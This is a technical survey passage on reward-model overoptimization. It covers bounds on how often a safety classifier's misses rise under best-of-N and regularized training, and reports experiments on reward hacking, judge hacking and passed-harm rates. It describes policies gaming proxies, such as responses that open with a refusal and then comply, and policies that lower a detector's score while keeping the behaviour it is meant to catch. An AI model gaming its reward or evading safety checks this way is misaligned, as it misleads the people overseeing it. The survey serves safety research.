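Huang and colleagues also study reward models whose errors vary in size, using the mean squared error ε² on the base policy's outputs. They show that the resulting loss of true reward in best-of-N is at most about √(N·ε²), and construct cases where it grows that fast. If every error is a miss of size 1, then ε² equals q, and the simple bound Nq is smaller than √(Nq) whenever Nq is below 1. For training from preference data, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward model.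 They instead add chi-squared regularization by changing one line of a standard training method.

### When the error falls instead

The worst cases occur only if the misses score higher than nearly everything else the base policy writes. Best-of-100 makes an output more likely only if it scores in the top 4.5%. If all the misses are at the 99th percentile, each becomes 37 times as likely, and p rises to 3.7%. If they are at the 95th percentile, each becomes 0.62 times as likely, and p falls to 0.06%. At the 90th percentile, p falls to about three in a million.

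A larger n can therefore reduce the error. A miss at the 99th percentile is 37 times as likely to be selected under best-of-100 as in a single random draw, but only 0.04 times as likely under best-of-1,000, because some other draw almost always scores higher. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on the very highest-scoring draws, so p approaches 100% if those are misses and zero if they aren't. Calibration data that contain no misses can't show which case applies.

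Penalized training can also either raise or lower the miss rate. In the running example it raised the rate because the misses scored higher than the safe outputs. If the misses had scored 0.85, just above the threshold, the same training would have lowered the rate from 0.05% to 0.034%. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is also light-tailed but has no upper limit. They add that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

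Between these extremes, the bounds are valid but loose. The policy trained in the running example makes misses 2.7 times as likely and has a chi-squared divergence of 0.11 and a KL divergence of 0.10. With the certified q of 0.1%, these three figures limit p to 0.27%, 1.2% and 3.8% respectively, while the actual p is 0.14%. Most of the divergence came from eliminating blocked outputs, which did no harm.

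The density ratio gives the best of these limits but is the hardest to obtain for a trained policy. A developer can compute the ratio for any one output from the two models' probabilities, but can't check every possible output to find the largest ratio. KL is an average that training software routinely reports. Chi-squared is also an average, but a few very rare outputs with huge ratios can dominate it, and a sample may contain none of them.

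### Using what the classifier gets right

The bounds so far use only the miss rate and the size of the shift. They don't account for the classifier being right about most outputs, or for the fact that raising its score should usually make the policy safer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this information to bound the average true reward of an optimized policy.

They call a proxy reward r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that come up under the base policy. The two rewards can disagree by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars affect the flow of many human drivers. Average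 speed is a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. But a policy optimized for speed parks its cars on the highway on-ramps, which keeps traffic on the highway moving freely but prevents the drivers behind them from getting on.

A learned reward model usually satisfies the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if its mean squared error on the base policy's data is at most δ times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − δ.

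Their main theorem is a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The proof has the same structure as that of the chi-squared bound on p. We rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives the theorem.

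We can apply it to the running example by giving each safe output a true reward of 1 and each harmful one 0, with the classifier's score as the proxy. Under the base policy, the correlation r is 0.60. Training at η = 0.1 raises the average score by 0.32 standard deviations, and the square root of the chi-squared divergence is 0.33. The guaranteed gain is therefore

(0.323 − 0.799 × 0.332) / 0.602 = 0.096 standard deviations

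One standard deviation of the true reward is 14 percentage points, so the share of safe outputs must rise by at least 1.3 points. It rises by 1.9 points, from 98% to 99.86%. The theorem also limits the miss rate, because misses are harmful outputs and no more than 0.7% of outputs can now be harmful. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this policy isn't reward hacking, even though its miss rate has nearly tripled.

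The guarantee weakens quickly under stronger optimization, such as best-of-100 sampling. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is 7.02, so the bound is positive only if r exceeds about 0.93. At r = 0.9, the bound allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.6 standard deviations.

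For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, but the lower bound is not positive for any policy. A developer can still use the bound as a check, because a positive bound means the true reward has risen.

### Small changes over many steps

The theorem measures the shift in a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. Training with a KL penalty usually compares only the policies' choices of action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that gives one response to a prompt. They can differ greatly for an agent that acts many times.

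Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of taking an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file, and a new policy raises that chance to 1%. The KL divergence per step is only 0.014 nats. But over 100 steps, the chance of having taken the action at least once rises from 9.5% to 63%.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the penalty compares only single actions, there is always some environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective while its true reward falls below the base policy's. The theorem covers every f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, and every increasing way of scaling the penalty. As in the file example, the policy in their proof doubles a small chance of moving to a state it never leaves. The same failure occurs in their glucose simulator, where a policy gives a patient slightly less insulin each time because the proxy counts the cost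 of the drug. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

### Results in five environments

To test the theory, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in the traffic and glucose environments and three others: a pandemic simulator, a chatbot and a small grid world. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. For the chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

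Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, because a policy's occupancy measure is too complicated to compute directly. The network's output estimates the log density ratio, which ORPO uses to penalize the reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better throughout.

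| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, single actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, single actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
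| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. Penalties on single actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose environments. A penalty on occupancy gave the best result in all four environments with many steps.

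The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared did better in all four environments when the penalty covered states and actions together, but KL did better in two of the four when the penalty covered states alone. The chatbot results differ by 0.13, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of weights. That matters in practice because they picked the best weight for each method using the true reward, which a real developer can't see.

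### The worst reward consistent with the evidence

ORPO optimizes one proxy and subtracts a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Writing g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, they find that the worst-case true gain, also in standard deviations, is

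r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The new term g² accounts for the part of the shift that went into raising the proxy. In the running example, it increases the guaranteed rise in safe outputs from 1.3 to 1.84 percentage points, compared with an actual rise of 1.86. At most 0.16% of outputs can then be harmful, and the true figure is 0.14%.

Such a tight bound needs an accurate value of r. The running example's calibration data contain no misses, so the developer would estimate r as about 0.62 instead of 0.60. With that estimate, the new formula gives a bound on harmful outputs that is below the 0.14% the policy actually produces. To be safe, the developer would have to use a lower confidence limit on r.

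Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their policies beat ORPO on worst-case reward and were competitive with it on the true reward. They also found that ORPO improved when they trained its second network more thoroughly, because poor estimates of the density ratio had let policies enter situations that the base policy never visits.

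In such situations the density ratio is infinite, and none of these bounds applies. Liu and colleagues exclude trajectories that reach them from the worst-case scores and report their frequency separately. They describe detecting such rare cases as an open problem.

Preparing for every possible reward can also make a policy too cautious. To reduce this caution, Liu and colleagues tried a version restricted to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. It performed best when the worst case was limited to those features, but performed worse when the evaluation used features missing from training.

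### A limit on useful change

A cap on the density ratio or the chi-squared divergence restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem in 0.1% of attempts, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. This is the penalized-training example with solutions in place of misses. At η = 0.1, the KL penalty allows the success rate to rise to 96%, but the chi-squared penalty limits it to 1.1%. Any method that raises it to 50% produces a chi-squared divergence of at least 249, and a cap high enough to allow that would also allow a 0.1% miss rate to rise to 50%.

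No algorithm avoids this trade-off entirely. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues compare an algorithm's output with a better policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base policy is C − 1. For any algorithm that learns about quality only through the reward model, they construct a case where its output falls short of the better policy by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). With C = 250 and ε² = 0.001, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tight limit on the shift therefore sacrifices the least quality when the base policy already does the desired thing fairly often.

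Researchers still disagree about which kind of limit is best. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the chi-squared method, either in performance or in the number of samples it needed. They judge a policy by how often people would prefer its outputs to the base policy's, and a reward model by how often it ranks a pair of outputs wrongly. By these standards, they prove that best-of-N is optimal if N is chosen well, but that it still exploits the reward model's errors when N is too large. Their remedy penalizes an output's probability only where it exceeds M times its probability under the base policy, and they prove that the resulting performance doesn't decline as N grows.

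## How much does the error rise in experiments?

Best-of-100 can make misses 95 times as likely or nearly eliminate them, depending on how the misses score. To measure the effect in practice, an experimenter needs both the learned score that drives the optimization and a trusted score that plays no part in it, for every output. Human labels are the obvious choice for the trusted score, but following a policy through many levels of optimization takes more labels than most researchers can afford.

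### A large model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to avoid the cost. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

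With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets the early rise and β sets the later loss, and larger proxies had a smaller β. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. If it peaked at n = 32 (2.5 nats), the gain would be gone by n = 60,000 (10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

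In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, because the score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty weight. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

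The rise and fall in the gold score probably have different causes. If a proxy equals true quality plus well-behaved random noise, optimization partly selects for lucky noise, so the gold gain is smaller than the proxy gain but never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its score no longer follows quality. They add that their curves may not hold for policies capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs were not.

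### How much optimization do the labels support?

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Above that, more data helped, but the team found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using newer and larger models.

Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model compare them in pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

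The law comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, and p the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. (In this formula p is not the miss rate.) Then

average gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

So the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The proof gives one bound for each of the two limits.

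A policy with no information about the rewards picks responses of average quality. Shifting a normal distribution up by t standard deviations requires a KL divergence of t²/2 nats, which is the smallest divergence that raises the average by that much. A policy limited to K nats can therefore raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

The second concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of these could answer the prompt at hand. The data give no reason to expect any other response to be better than average. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect use of the data can't gain more than this, with m ≈ 2pM.

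A developer should therefore increase the budget K in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one allows changes that the labels don't support. If one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons support about 6.4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n with n around 1,600. Ten times as many comparisons support 8.7 nats, or n around 16,000, but this raises the ceiling on the gain only from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations.

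For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the measured peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%. The two functions are almost linearly related over this range of M, so they can't be distinguished using the smallest proxy's results. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels had no noise.

There are three reasons for caution in using the law. First, Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit of more comparisons can't be separated from that of more varied prompts. Their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. Second, they found each peak using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. Third, they tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalized training, but didn't train a policy.

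The law also limits the gain without limiting the loss beyond the peak, and for a safety classifier the loss matters more.

### What a fixed test set can't distinguish

Developers who find a flaw in a reward model usually correct it and then check the corrected model on a benchmark. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ask what such a check can establish. They study corrections that remove one unwanted influence on the score, such as a preference for long answers. To judge a correction, they compare the policy optimized on the original reward with the policy optimized on the corrected one:

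| Change in true reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

(If the true reward stays the same, the correction either had no effect or moved the problem elsewhere at no cost.)

Their first theorem concerns scores on a fixed audit distribution, such as a benchmark. They construct four base policies that lead to the four outcomes in the table, while keeping the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the penalty weight and the audit distribution the same. Any score computed from the audit data, such as ranking accuracy, win rate or correlation with length, is therefore identical in all four cases, even if the audit includes the true reward of every output.

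The reason is that a benchmark shows how the reward model scores outputs but not how often a particular policy writes them. A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. A length penalty takes 0.3 off the score of long answers, and two developers apply it to different base policies:

| Kind of answer | True reward | Old score | New score | Share under policy A | Share under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
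| Long, correct | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| Short, correct | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 49.9% | 40% |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 10% |

With KL-penalized training at η = 0.1, the correction raises policy A's average true reward from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers policy B's from 0.88 to 0.73, although both developers see the same benchmark results. Policy B's average falls because wrong answers rise from 2.5% to 23% of the optimized policy's output.

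The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also assumes that the audit distribution stays fixed while the base policy changes. In the running example, the calibration data come from the base policy itself, so a developer with unlimited data of that kind could calculate the optimum for each prompt from the exponential formula. But a sample of 3,000 outputs can easily contain none of the rare outputs that matter.

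A second theorem shows that an evaluation can distinguish the four outcomes if it also includes outputs from the policies optimized before and after the correction. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the change in true reward and the changes in the other features. In the terms of performative prediction, the developer has to estimate the performative risk directly. This requires trusted labels on the new outputs, and it can rule out only the side effects that were measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two base policies, and tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

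Their own experiment shows a displaced bias in ordinary training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on a reward model's score minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
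| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended and didn't change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but the share of wrong free-text answers rose from 44% to 59%. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the base model's level, so the damage came from the penalty rather than the training itself.

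Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method for removing the influence of response length on reward. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But when they used the corrected models for best-of-n selection on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere.

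### When the optimized score is a safety classifier

Direct tests that use a safety classifier as the reward are recent. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using as the reward the output of Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also scored the responses but were not part of the reward.

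The measure closest to the miss rate is what Lee and colleagues call the passed-harm rate. It is the share of all responses to harmful prompts that a reference model classifies as harmful and Jev passes with at least 93% confidence. The figures below compare the rate in the first 50 training steps, used as the starting value instead of the untrained policy's rate, with the rate in the second half of training. They are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Qwen3Guard as the reference model.

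| Reward | Harmful responses | Share of those that Jev confidently passed | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Pass/fail, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Pass/fail, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The last column, like q, is the product of the other two. In all four runs, Jev missed a growing share of the harmful responses. When the reward was Jev's probability, total harm fell faster than that share grew, so the passed-harm rate fell. The rate fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward, significantly in seven. When the reward was 1 for a probability of harm below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the passed-harm rate rose by factors of 1.6 and 1.9.

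The rise didn't appear on standard benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the base model complied with 28.7% of the requests, and compliance was 16.3% and 16.7% at the end of the two pass/fail runs.

In the running example, the raw score did more damage than a pass/fail reward, because the missed outputs outscored the safe ones. Here the pass/fail reward did more damage, which would make sense if Jev usually gave the harmful responses it passed a slightly worse score than safe ones. The raw score would then still discourage those responses, while a pass/fail reward wouldn't. Lee and colleagues instead point to their training method, which learns from differences within groups of eight responses. Under the pass/fail reward, 92% of groups had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. They also found that the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health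 prompts, and that gpt-oss-120b didn't confirm it there.

The trusted scores in this experiment also come from learned models. Two people labelled 200 responses from two of the probability-reward runs. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label, so the reference models overstated the passed-harm rate seven- to ninefold. Nobody audited the pass/fail runs, but if the same factor applied to them, the 3.93% rate would fall to about 0.5%. The annotators often disagreed with each other, which suggests that many of these responses are borderline.

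A reference model can also understate the rise. When Lee and colleagues used the open classifier WildGuard as the reward, passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard, but according to gpt-oss-120b it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run and by less in the other. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard flagged only 18 of 310 such responses.

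One proposed safeguard is to score the trained policy again with a panel of verifiers it never trained against. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, explains that the panel should fail a policy that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier. This works only if the panel's mistakes differ from those of the original verifier. In a human-labelled test set, Lee and colleagues found 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of them and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three.

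Some studies of safety training measure harm with the same kind of learned score they train on. In Safe RLHF, a widely used method, one reward model scores helpfulness and a separate cost model scores harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes these cost models for learning from rankings, which force one response in each pair to receive a higher cost even when both are harmless. According to the paper, the resulting scores penalize certain words regardless of context. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) plots the harmfulness of its policies' responses as measured by its own trained cost model, so any response that the model wrongly rates as harmless counts as harmless in the plot.

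### Filtering first, then picking the best

Many systems use the safety classifier only as a filter and don't optimize its score. They use another score, usually helpfulness, to choose among the outputs that pass. The bounds still apply, because this selection also makes some outputs more likely than others.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested this arrangement on 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. They drew 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and returned the response that a reward model ranked highest. They used HarmBench's classifier as the trusted score.

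With one response per prompt, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were harmful. With the best of 256, the figure rose to 13.4% when a reward model called Beaver ranked the responses, but fell to 6.8% when a newer one called Skywork ranked the same responses. The filter and its errors were identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the reward models ranked the harmful responses that passed against the safe ones. In 1.6% of cases, no safe response passed the filter. The best harmful response outranked the best safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

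Both changes are small compared with the worst case, which Wachi and colleagues show can occur. They prove that if the rewards for misses have a heavier upper tail than the rewards for safe outputs, the chance of selecting a miss approaches 100% as n grows, however rare misses are. In a simulation where 1% of outputs were misses and their rewards were much noisier than those of safe outputs, the share of misses among returned outputs rose from 2.3% to 99.96% at n = 8,192.

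### From graded rewards to pass or fail

Gao and colleagues' curves describe an average of graded scores, so they don't predict how often harmful outputs clear a threshold. The closest well-measured analogue is a judge of mathematical answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The reward was a language model's estimate that an answer was correct, made without seeing the reference answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers, then tracked the share of wrong answers that scored above it.

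| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers accepted before training | In steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% |

Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four points in any of the 12 pairings of judge and policy. The wrong solutions that judges accepted were often fluent, with a small mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training generally accepted fewer wrong ones afterwards, so a static test partly predicts how reliable a judge will be after training.

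Wang used no KL penalty, and the policies moved so far that the KL bound no longer limited the miss rate. With the 3B judge and the smaller policy, about 20% of all answers were wrong and accepted at the start, so the bound allows a miss rate of 100% at any divergence above log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. When the judge was accepting about half of the wrong answers, these policies had moved between 5.0 and 7.3 nats.

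The increases are much larger than in Lee and colleagues' experiment, even though both used graded rewards. This is probably because a policy under safety training can always refuse, which scores well and really is safe, while a small model has no such easy way to become correct. When Wang trained on the true labels instead, accuracy rose by only 5.4 points for the larger policy and not detectably for the smaller one. But refusing can make a policy less helpful. In Lee and colleagues' Llama runs with Jev's probability alone as the reward, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on ordinary instructions only 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a reward for helpfulness raised this to 59% and 53%, and the passed-harm rate still fell.

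The kind of error matters more than the error rate. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments on pass/fail rewards. In one, the experimenters flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and one model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without flips. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy can learn to trigger the second kind of error but not the first, and a fixed test that reports only an error rate doesn't distinguish between them. Policies trained against a detector have also sometimes learned to lower its score without dropping the behaviour the detector is meant to catch.

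Pass/fail rewards have the advantage of treating all passing outputs alike, so those outputs keep their relative proportions at the exact optimum of KL-penalized training. The miss rate on a prompt therefore can't exceed its value before training divided by the share of outputs that passed before training. If every prompt has the same shares as the running example, the 0.056% reached at η = 0.1 is already practically at that limit, and a smaller η would hardly raise it.

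The rise in Lee and colleagues' pass/fail runs fits this limit only if the misses came mainly from prompts on which Jev rejected about 40% to 50% of the responses. That is possible, since a model that often complies with a request produces more harmful responses of both kinds, those Jev blocks and those it misses. But the penalty weight in these runs was only 0.001, which does little to keep the passing outputs in their old proportions during training.

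## Which stability conditions does the theory require?

A developer who keeps retraining the classifier on the optimized policy's outputs needs to know whether the process will converge, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when it does. Let G(θ) be the model obtained by retraining on the data that θ produces. A model θ is stable if G(θ) = θ.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem has three conditions:

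- The loss is strongly convex. Its slope in θ rises by at least γ for every unit that θ increases, whatever the case z. (With several parameters, the slope becomes a gradient.)
- The loss is jointly smooth. Its slope in θ changes by at most β when either θ or z moves by one unit.
- The distribution map has sensitivity L. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most L·d apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. (Perdomo and colleagues write ε for L.)

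If L is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most ρ = Lβ/γ.

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart. With a single parameter it goes as follows:

1. The two models' data distributions are at most L·d apart.
2. At any given θ, the slope of the average loss therefore differs between the two distributions by at most β·L·d.
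3. The model retrained on the first distribution sits where the slope is zero. On the second distribution, the slope at that point is at most β·L·d in size.
4. The slope on the second distribution changes by at least γ per unit, so it reaches zero within a distance of β·L·d/γ, or ρd.

Two models that are d apart are thus at most ρd apart after retraining. When ρ is below 1, G is a contraction and, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, has exactly one fixed point, which is the stable model. Retraining leaves this model unchanged and moves any other model closer to it every round. The argument needs joint smoothness only for changes in the data.

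Convergence is fast unless ρ is close to 1. Reducing the distance to the stable point by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 rounds of retraining at ρ = 0.5, 66 at ρ = 0.9 and 688 at ρ = 0.99. The coin from the earlier example has ρ = 0.2, which is why its retrained models moved from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248 toward 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example that can fall on either side of the limit, depending on L. The model predicts a number θ, the outcome is always 1 + Lθ, and the loss is (outcome − θ)². Both β and γ are 2, so ρ equals L. Retraining sets θ to the last outcome.

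| L | Models in successive rounds | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … | none |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, … | −2 |

If L = 0.5, each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable model. If L = 1.5, a stable model exists, but each round increases the distance to it by 50%.

The theorem covers the worst case, so retraining can converge on a particular problem under weaker conditions. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with data on about 18,000 borrowers, in which each applicant could adjust three of ten features in response to a credit model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The team also tried a version that needs less computation because it takes only one gradient step per round. The theory sets a stricter limit on L for this version,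 and none of their settings met it, but the version still converged for small L.

The theorem also assumes that the learner has access to the whole distribution in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require L to be less than half of γ/β, and the sample size they require grows exponentially with the number of features.

### What happens without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues show that dropping any one condition can make retraining fail. In each of their examples, the outcome y depends only on the parameter θ in use.

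| Missing condition | Loss | Outcome y | Models in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | βyθ, with θ from −1 to 1 | Lθ | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| Joint smoothness | C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)² | 0.1θ | 2, −5, 2, −5, … |
| L below γ/β | (y − θ)² | 1 + 1.5θ | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, … |
| Any finite L | (y − θ)², with θ from 0 to 1 | 1 if θ < 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

In the first row, the loss is a straight line in θ, so the best model is at one end of the allowed range. A positive θ makes y positive, which makes −1 the best model, and deploying −1 then makes +1 the best model. Retraining therefore alternates between the two for every L above zero. A stable model exists at θ = 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there. Convergence here depends on strong convexity, which in ordinary machine learning mostly affects the speed of training.

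The second loss has a kink where yθ = −1. If C is large, the learner moves θ as far as needed to reach the flat part beyond the kink, and a small change in y can shift that part to very different values of θ.

In the last row, the models θ = 0.4999 and θ = 0.5 are almost identical but produce opposite outcomes, so the map has no finite L. No model is stable. Every model that retraining deploys has a loss of 1, the highest possible, because it predicts 1 when the outcome is 0 and 0 when the outcome is 1. The performative optimum, θ = 1/2, has a loss of only 0.25, but retraining would replace it after one round.

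Jumps like this occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it, so a tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome a lot.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

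If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, Perdomo and colleagues prove that

distance between any stable model and any optimal model ≤ 2 · L_z · L / γ

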